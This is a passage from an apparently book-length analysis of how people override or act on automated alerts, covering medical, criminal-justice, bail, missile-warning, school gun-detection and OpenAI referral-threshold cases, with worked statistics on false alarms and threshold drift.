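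Doctors in emergency departments also override low scores, and here the outcome is rare. The HEART score gives a patient with chest pain 0 to 2 points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood. Doctors can usually send home a patient who scores below 4. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 33,392 such patients at six emergency departments from 2021 to 2023. Doctors admitted 2,101 of them, or 6.3%, despite the low score.

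Within 30 days, 1.90% of the admitted patients had died, had a heart attack or needed a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 0.26% of those sent home. After adjusting for the total score, age, two chronic diseases and other factors, Wang and colleagues found that the odds of such an event were 5.16 times as high for admitted patients (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 7.82). If admission is treated as the doctors' own alert, their hit rate was 33% (40 of the 120 events) and their false-alarm rate was about 6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The doctors identified real additional risk, but the other 80 events were among patients they sent home.

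Some of that difference comes from how the outcomes were recorded. Of the 40 events among admitted patients, 29 were procedures, and doctors are more likely to find and treat a narrowed artery in someone they have already admitted. The hospitals could also lose track of discharged patients who fell ill elsewhere. Counting only deaths and heart attacks leaves 11 events among admitted patients (0.52%) and 31 among the rest (0.10%). The ratio is still about five to one, but those deaths may have had any cause, and a few missed ones could change the ratio considerably.

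Much of what the doctors knew was already on the patient's chart. Doctors admitted 19 of the 21 patients with the highest troponin rating. That rating is alarming on its own, but it adds only two points to the total score, which can still be below 4. Doctors were also much more likely to admit patients whose troponin had changed between tests, but these changes are not part of the score. The comparison of outcomes was adjusted for the total score but not for these changes, so they may explain part of the fivefold difference. A hospital could add this information to the formula, which would probably shrink the doctors' advantage. Doctors also differed among themselves. The odds of admitting a similar patient at one hospital were a fifth of those at another.

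People who assess offenders raise scores too, and with much worse results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used the records of 40,539 people whom staff had assessed with an Ontario tool for predicting reoffending. The tool adds up risk factors and assigns a risk level, which the assessor can change. Assessors changed the level in 15.4% of cases and raised it in 94.1% of those, moving roughly 5,900 people up and 370 down. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

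Other research on offenders has found similar results. A common measure of a tool's predictive accuracy is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above one who does not, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, this chance averaged 67% before the override and 59% afterwards. The overrides therefore removed about half of the tool's advantage over a coin toss in the cases that assessors had picked out as exceptions. With a related tool, overrides reduced accuracy most for people convicted of sexual offences, perhaps because assessors overestimate how well a disturbing crime predicts reoffending.

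These comparisons also have a selective labels problem. A higher risk level can bring closer supervision, which might prevent crimes or catch more of them, and either effect would distort the measured accuracy of the adjusted levels. But only a large preventive effect could explain the whole loss of accuracy, and the studies cover several tools and justice systems.

Police in Spain can raise the risk level that software assigns to victims of partner violence. The Interior Ministry has run the system, VioGén, since 2007. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the woman, the man and the reported abuse, and the software assigns a level that determines how much protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the assigned level in 95% of cases. This may be because officers rarely knew anything that the questionnaire left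 out, or because they trusted the software too much, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

Leaving a level unchanged can have terrible consequences. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 killed women covered by a judicial review as at negligible or low risk. The system puts most women in its lower levels, where even a good system would have some deaths, so these figures alone do not show that officers ignored warning signs. A proper test would take women who started at the same level and compare those whom officers moved up with those they did not. Even this could mislead, because the women moved up would get more protection, which might make them safer. Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the reported figures describe its predecessor.

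### Dismissing alerts

Screeners in Allegheny County were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked that way by mistake. They overrode the label more often when it was wrong, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Outside the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that screeners noticed when a score was too high.

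One possible reason is that a serious history in the records gives a screener a definite reason to raise a low score, whereas a screener who lowers a high score has to trust that nothing is missing from the records. Screeners may also have preferred to investigate when in doubt. Upward and downward overrides are harder to compare because only a downward override of the mandatory label requires the extra work of getting a supervisor's approval.

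The clearest results on downward overrides come from a small trial at a Shanghai hospital, reported in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Two junior pharmacists checked 213 prescriptions for errors such as a wrong dose or a drug that did not suit the diagnosis. One pharmacist checked each prescription alone, and the other checked it with alerts from Qwen3-14B, a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers and could draw on the drugs' package inserts. Two senior pharmacists separately judged every prescription without seeing these results, and a third settled their disagreements.

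The senior pharmacists found errors in 62 prescriptions. The model flagged all 62 and another 15 that were fine. The junior pharmacists accepted 66 of these 77 alerts and overrode 11. Ten of the overrides were right, and the other let through the only error that the assisted pharmacists missed. Working alone, the pharmacists found only 34 of the 62 errors.

Since 81% of the alerts were real, a pharmacist who dismissed alerts at random would have been right only about 19% of the time, so being right on ten out of 11 overrides is impressive. But 11 is a very small sample, and the pharmacists' long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%.

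The pharmacists also accepted five of the 15 false alarms. When the senior panel re-examined prescriptions that it had passed but someone had flagged, it decided that three did contain errors. The assisted pharmacists had caught all three, so by this count they accepted only two of 12 false alarms. But the panel knew that someone had flagged these prescriptions, which may have made it more willing to agree.

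This trial avoids the selective labels problem because the experts judged all 213 prescriptions, whether or not anyone had flagged them. Each alert also came with the relevant text from the package insert, which gave the pharmacists evidence they could check. The trial's main weakness as a guide to rare dangers is that 29% of the prescriptions contained errors. Liu and colleagues estimate that if only 5% did, the share of alerts that were real would fall from about 80% to 35%, and warn that this could make alert fatigue worse.

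### Judges who override in both directions

The most careful test of overrides comes from the courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges, who were free to disagree, released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing.

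A judge might override the algorithm because they assess the risk differently, or because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a hypothetical version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. If the defendants the judge released committed more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released, the judge's overrides had made the decisions less accurate.

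This comparison requires knowing how the detained defendants would have behaved. Within any shift, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the share that judge released, then extended the trend to 100% to estimate the rate if the court had released everybody. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

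Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random (standard error 14 percentage points). Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. The judges may therefore have detained people who were safer than average, though the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

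The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience made no measurable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the 10% who beat the algorithm.

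The better judges differed from the weaker ones in the information they used beyond the algorithm's inputs. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

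The results assume that the trend continues to 100% release, and they held up when the researchers estimated the trend in other ways or counted only some kinds of misconduct. Without the random assignment, the researchers would have had to allow for the detained defendants behaving anywhere from perfectly to terribly, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Most organisations that review alerts have the same problem, because nobody assigns their cases at random or follows up the ones they drop.

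The comparison covers all of a judge's decisions together, so it can't show whether wrongly releasing people or wrongly detaining them did more harm. The raw data don't show this either. Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with it, but they also had higher risk scores. Their misconduct rate would have been higher even if the judges had picked the safest of them to release.

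### Why some overrides help

Upward overrides helped in chest pain and child welfare cases but hurt in offender cases, and the pharmacists' downward overrides mostly worked, so direction alone does not explain when overrides help.

Private information, which the reviewer has and the system lacks, explains more of the difference between helpful and harmful overrides. The call screeners had the correct family records, and the doctors could see the patient and the changing blood test results. Bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness and the details of the charge, but using them made most judges' decisions worse. Extra information helps only if the reviewer knows how much it matters, and a vivid but uninformative detail can be worse than no extra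 information.

People could learn how much such facts matter by finding out how their decisions turned out. A judge hears about mistaken releases but never about mistaken detentions, which would teach the judge to detain more people but not which ones. Pharmacists can look up the correct dose, so they can discover a mistake without waiting for a patient to be harmed. None of these studies varied only the feedback, so its importance here is a plausible guess.

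Incentives affect overrides even when the information does not change. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that they made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

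Fear of blame may also be why assessors in Ontario raised risk levels about 16 times as often as they lowered them. Like the analysts who check gun images, they could be blamed for a missed danger, while a false alarm mostly harms other people. Rules about who may override an alert, and with whose approval, can strengthen or weaken that pressure.

Rarity makes all of this harder to learn and measure. Even in the chest pain study, where the doctors' overrides did pick out riskier patients, about 98% of the patients they admitted had no event within 30 days. A doctor who made 20 such admissions a year would see an event follow one of them about once every two and a half years.

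Researchers face the same shortage of events. Suppose 1% of the alerts a team accepts are real, and researchers want to know whether the alerts it dismisses are real only half as often. They would need to establish the outcome of about 4,700 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judging individual reviewers takes more alerts. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases and 80 instances of misconduct each, and Angelova and colleagues still found their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to rely on. A reviewer whose alerts are 1% real would have to review 8,000 alerts to see 80 real events. At the Illinois computing centre, where one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, a reviewer would need more than a million alerts.

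## Rules for cancelling, escalating and reporting an alert

Organisations can seldom tell from outcomes which reviewers override alerts well, so many limit what a reviewer can decide alone. They may ask for a written reason, a colleague's agreement or a reading from a second instrument. They may also set in advance how serious a case must be before anyone calls the police. Most of these rules make one decision harder than the alternative, which affects which mistakes reviewers make.

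### Reasons and second reviewers

Hospitals use the term "soft stop" for an alert that a doctor can click past. A hospital can strengthen a soft stop by requiring the doctor to give a reason. The reasons leave a record that someone can audit, and a doctor who can't think of one may reconsider. But doctors may just get used to picking the first reason on the list. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a mild rule of this kind in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The clinicians in the trial were ordering warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with a common type of painkiller. The alert that required a response changed prescribing no more than a standard alert that didn't.

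Adding a second reviewer has opposite effects depending on which of the first reviewer's decisions that person checks. In the example of a million cases, the first reviewer confirmed 589 of the 10,098 alerts and dismissed the other 9,509. The table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer with the same hit rate (90%) and false-alarm rate (5%), assuming the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

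| What the second reviewer checks | Extra reviews | Real events confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 89 | 500 |
| The first reviewer's confirmations | 589 | 80 | 25 |
| The first reviewer's dismissals | 9,509 | 98 | 975 |

Having a second reviewer check confirmations takes little work but loses nine real events. Having them check dismissals instead recovers nine, but it takes more than 1,000 reviews for each one and nearly doubles the number of harmless cases treated as dangerous. Allegheny County chose to check dismissals when it required a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" report uninvestigated. Either way, the second reviewer helps less if they can see what the first one decided, because agreeing is easier than judging the case afresh.

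Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The act's high-risk uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping police assess who may become a victim of crime, as Spain's VioGén does.

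These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 gives overseers the means to override a system but does not specify how much evidence they need to do so.

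### Hard stops and the warfarin trial

A hard stop blocks an action that the software flags as dangerous. Some hard stops let the user continue after a substantial extra step, such as consulting a pharmacist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review.

The best-known trial of a hard stop began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. Brian Strom and his colleagues wanted to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

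*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes an alert for two drugs, one of them an antibiotic. When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the computer displayed a message that it could not process the order. The clinician could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

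The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to the hard stop or to the hospital's usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the hard-stop group, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) got the desirable response. In the usual-practice group, 148 orders would have triggered the alert, and 20 of them (13.5%) got the desirable response.

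The 88% fall in reordering that Strom and Schinnar report, after adjustment, is a fall in the odds. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. This is still a large effect for a drug alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The researchers also checked every month for patients whom the alert had kept from getting a drug they needed, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether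 the trial was ethical, because it was sure the hard stop would work and did not want to deny it to the control group.

It is hard to say whether the board was right to stop the trial. The alerts in the hard-stop group concerned only 52 patients. If the responses were spread evenly among them, the hard stop changed the immediate decision for about 23 more patients than the pharmacists' calls would have, or roughly six patients for each treatment it delayed. Whether that justified the delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, and the trial did not measure bleeding. Strom and Schinnar say they do not know whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

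The hospitals went back to having pharmacists call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, Strom said, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A pharmacist can listen to such a reason, while the software allowed only the one exception its designers had thought of. There is less evidence for alerts that do not interrupt the prescriber. Every study of them in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported good results, but none was randomised.

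Hard stops work best when the alert is nearly always right and the blocked action can wait. Most alerts about rare dangers are false, so a hard stop on dismissals would mainly delay correct decisions. If it added five minutes to each of the 9,509 dismissals in the example, reviewers would need 792 hours on top of the 168 they needed to look at every alert.

### Staged confirmation of missile warnings

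Staged confirmation allows small, reversible steps on weak evidence but requires more evidence for drastic ones. The American missile warning system worked this way during the Cold War. After a series of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater described its stages in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) relied on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. A heat source such as a fire might set off a satellite alert, but it should not look like a missile on radar. If each kind of sensor falsely reported an attack on one day in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so on the same day once in a million days.

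A doubtful reading led to a "missile display conference", in which duty officers at four command posts compared what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could order steps to protect American forces. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and there had never been a missile attack conference.

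One of the four events happened shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post showed a massive Soviet strike. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations within minutes. Neither showed any missiles, so the officers cancelled the alert.

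Data from a simulated attack had entered the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault. It calls the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, expected this to prevent a repeat.

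At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed missiles from submarines.

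Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Satellite and radar data that reached their command posts without passing through NORAD showed no missiles. The numbers on the screens also differed from one command post to another and followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The satellites and radars were working properly, but an officer who saw their data only through NORAD's messages would have had no independent check, however many sensors there were. Two sources confirm each other only if their data also reach the reviewer by separate routes.

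The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and bomber crews had to start their engines again.

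NORAD then changed the format of its line checks and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to other command posts. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer usually had to first compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. That comparison takes some of the few minutes in which the aircraft could escape a real attack, which is why Hart and Goldwater considered the early engine starts prudent.

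At least one false alarm nearly reached the president by another route. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. from his military assistant, who eventually told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning Carter when the assistant called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a 3 a.m. call better, because the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m.

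Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, arguing that officers might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Hart and Goldwater worried about the opposite mistake, and asked whether officers busy tracing stray data would have recognised a real attack that followed. These incidents cannot settle either question, because all the alerts were false and none came during a crisis.

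#### What Petrov's judgement rested on

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker responsible, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), for validating satellite warnings before sending them to the main warning centre. He correctly decided that this warning was false.

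Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports two reasons that Petrov later gave. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, but the system showed only five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed no sign of an attack.

The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. If Petrov decided within that time, he had no independent reading that could settle whether the attack was real, unlike the American officers in 1979 and 1980.

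His judgement therefore rested mostly on the number of missiles. Suppose he thought that a real attack had a 1% chance of starting with so few, while a faulty satellite had a 50% chance of showing so few. Seeing so few would then have multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 50. This reasoning was sound if his briefings were right about American plans. But it would also have made a false alarm showing hundreds of launches look real, and Forden points out that the Soviet Union might then have launched its own missiles.

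In the Los Angeles Times interview *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov admitted he had been far from certain. According to the article, he told his commander that the system was giving false information. But Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and suggest that the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically.

If Petrov really thought the warning was as likely to be true as false, the safest report might have been that it was unconfirmed. Staged confirmation depends on people passing on their doubts along with their conclusions, because those at the next stage may have better evidence. But if those people are likely to overreact, reviewers have a reason to sound more certain than they feel. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, played down Petrov's role, saying that Soviet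 leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating.

The satellite had probably registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the glow of missile engines. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so that the same reflection could not cause false alarms from both satellites.

### A cancellation that did not reach the principal

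At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, reviewers correctly cancelled a gun alert, but the police came anyway. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, trained safety staff must validate or cancel every gun alert. They notify the police about validated alerts and take no further action on cancelled ones. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only for their information.

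Three people cancelled the Kenwood alert: the executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a state facilitator who worked with the police department. The principal reported it to the school's police officer 11 minutes later.

Maryland's inspector general for education explained how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general warned in a report that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the later cancellation message. The principal also tried to contact safety staff. They noticed the cancellation only after speaking with the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

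Ten people in the police department had received the notification. The officer the principal called, or the precinct that officer called, could in principle have asked one of them whether the alert was still active. The published timeline includes no such check.

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. When nearly all alerts are false, sending each one to many people creates many chances for a mistake. Suppose reviewers cancel 3,000 alerts, each of which also went to 12 people who had no part in the decision. If each recipient acts on one in 10,000 cancelled alerts, the police will still respond to three or four of them.

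The school system said it had trained administrators in person before turning the software on, but it gave the inspector general no attendance logs, so investigators could not confirm this. The investigators recommended twice-yearly training, a review of how many people receive alerts, and the use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so everyone would see an alert in the same format. The school system has retrained administrators and told them to take concerns directly to senior staff.

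Training helps only if people remember it when they think a student has a gun. A system that replaced the original alert with the word "cancelled" would rely less on memory. The district could also send alerts to principals only after validation, although in a real attack people in the building would then have a minute or two less to lock doors.

In November 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reported that Taki Allen and three friends had sued the school system, the school board, the principal, a school safety officer, the police department and Omnilert's maker. The complaint alleges that eight officers, several with guns drawn, arrived in at least six cars and handcuffed and searched all four boys. It also alleges that the officers had not seen the cancellation. These claims have not yet been proved in court.

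### OpenAI's referral threshold

An alert that reviewers confirm may still fall short of the referral threshold, the standard it must meet before an organisation tells the police or another outside body. OpenAI's threshold came under scrutiny after 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". According to O’Leary, the human reviewers had considered both whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to report her.

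On 21 September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the complaint, citing whistleblowers and reporting by The Wall Street Journal, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders did not act on the warning. OpenAI has maintained that the case did not meet its threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* notes that Altman has publicly apologised for not alerting the police.

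If the allegation is true, new criteria would fix only part of the problem, since staff had already judged the case serious enough to report. OpenAI would also need a rule about who makes the final decision, or at least one requiring leaders to record their reasons for rejecting a staff recommendation to report.

The ban also did not stop her from using ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Banning a user can prevent misuse, but it can also leave the company unable to monitor someone who is becoming more dangerous.

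OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would report it. She dated the work with experts to several months before her letter of 26 February, so the company may have had new criteria before the attack. She did not mention any new review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

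OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the present procedure. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context and can dismiss a case, ban the user or escalate. A small number of cases receive a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This standard still includes the word "imminent", which is hard to reconcile with reporting an account eight months before an attack unless reviewers interpret it loosely.

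In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and claimed that these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without these figures, the total could reflect a low threshold for referral, a high one, or a large number of users.

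OpenAI linked to two news reports as support. One described a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, and his lawyer denies his guilt. He was therefore detained in June, so the referral cannot be one of the 200. The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the outcomes of its referrals.

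One argument for a lower threshold is that missing an attack does much more harm than making a needless referral. If it is 1,000 times as bad, a referral does less expected harm whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. Few people would call a 0.1% chance "credible". Requiring the danger to be imminent is also questionable, because an early report gives the police more time to assess the person. The police may also know things, such as earlier complaints or access to guns, that turn a weak sign into a strong one.

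A needless referral can do a great deal of harm, which is an argument against a low threshold. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing fiction or describing an intrusive thought, and an innocent person could spend weeks in custody. If a false referral does a tenth as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold rises to about 9%. The harm counted for a missed attack should also include only what police could have prevented, and nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

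Privacy is another objection to reporting. People tell ChatGPT about violent thoughts partly because they expect the conversation to stay private. If they expect a police visit instead, some will stop looking for help and others will move to unmonitored services. OpenAI would never have reported many of these people, so counts of false referrals do not include the harm to them.

A lower threshold would also add work for police. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI makes at least 800 referrals a year. If a lower threshold raised that to 8,000, and each took ten hours to investigate, the work would occupy about 45 full-time officers. Police could manage this workload if it were spread over many countries. But most of the added cases would be weaker, and officers who see repeated false reports may start to take OpenAI's referrals less seriously, as reviewers do with other alerts that are nearly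 always false.

A lower threshold is easier to justify for milder responses. OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. It could also have specialists re-examine worrying cases after a few weeks without telling anyone outside the company. For reports to the police, the strongest change would be to stop requiring that a threat be imminent but still require credible evidence. This would allow early reports without sending officers after every violent remark.

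## How a drifting baseline changes the alerts

An organisation sets its alert threshold, and its rules for acting on alerts, based on the cases it has seen so far, but later cases may be different. If a school tunes a gun detector in June, people will be wearing long coats and carrying umbrellas by November, and the same threshold will produce different alerts.

### Three kinds of change

Baseline drift happens when harmless cases start to score higher or lower. The base rate changes when real events become rarer or more common. Real events can also start to look different, for example when intruders switch to new tools.

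In the example of a million cases, the detector flags 1% of harmless cases. If their scores follow a bell curve, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If all the harmless scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above their new average, and 3.4% of harmless cases exceed it. Alerts rise from 10,098 to about 34,000, and precision falls from about 1% to 0.3%. At one minute per alert, reviewers would need 567 hours instead of 168.

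Strict thresholds are even more sensitive to drift because the far tail of a bell curve falls steeply. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson thought intrusion detectors would have to stay below, the same half-point rise would multiply false alarms by more than eight.

Suppose the harmless cases stay as they were, but real events become ten times rarer. The detector raises about 10,010 alerts, of which ten are real, so precision falls to 0.1%. The number of alerts drops by less than 1%, which would be hard to notice because a count of 10,000 varies by about 100 through chance alone.

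| Change | Alerts | Real events flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,098 | 99 of 100 | 1.0% |
| Harmless cases score 0.5 standard deviations higher | about 34,000 | 99 of 100 | 0.3% |
| Real events become ten times rarer | about 10,010 | about 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Real events score 2 standard deviations lower | about 10,060 | about 63 of 100 | 0.6% |

The change in the last row is the most dangerous, because the detector misses 37 real events instead of one while the queue looks the same. A team that monitors only its number of alerts would notice the change in harmless scores but not the other two.

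A shorter queue can also be a bad sign. If a dirty camera lens lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the effect is the same as raising the threshold. Precision improves, but the detector misses about three real events in 100 instead of one.

### Thresholds that follow recent readings

An adaptive threshold for new readings is calculated from earlier ones, so it moves when the background moves. Public health agencies have used such thresholds for decades to look for outbreaks in daily or weekly counts of illness.

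The simplest drifting baseline uses a rolling average. C1, a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calculates the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts. It raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. Tomorrow, today's count replaces the oldest one in the calculation.

That last step is also the weakness, because if today's count includes the start of an outbreak, the outbreak becomes part of the baseline and raises the mean and standard deviation. A related method, C2, leaves the two most recent days out of the baseline, a gap that *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* calls a guard band.

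Suppose a clinic normally sees an average of 20 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 4. An outbreak then adds 6 cases on the first day, 12 on the second, 18 on the third, and so on. The table shows the limits each method would set on average.

| Day of outbreak | Cases | Limit with no gap (C1) | Limit with a two-day gap (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 35 | 32 |
| 3 | 38 | 41 | 32 |
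| 5 | 50 | 60 | 41 |
| 7 | 62 | 79 | 60 |
| 8 | 68 | 85 | 70 |

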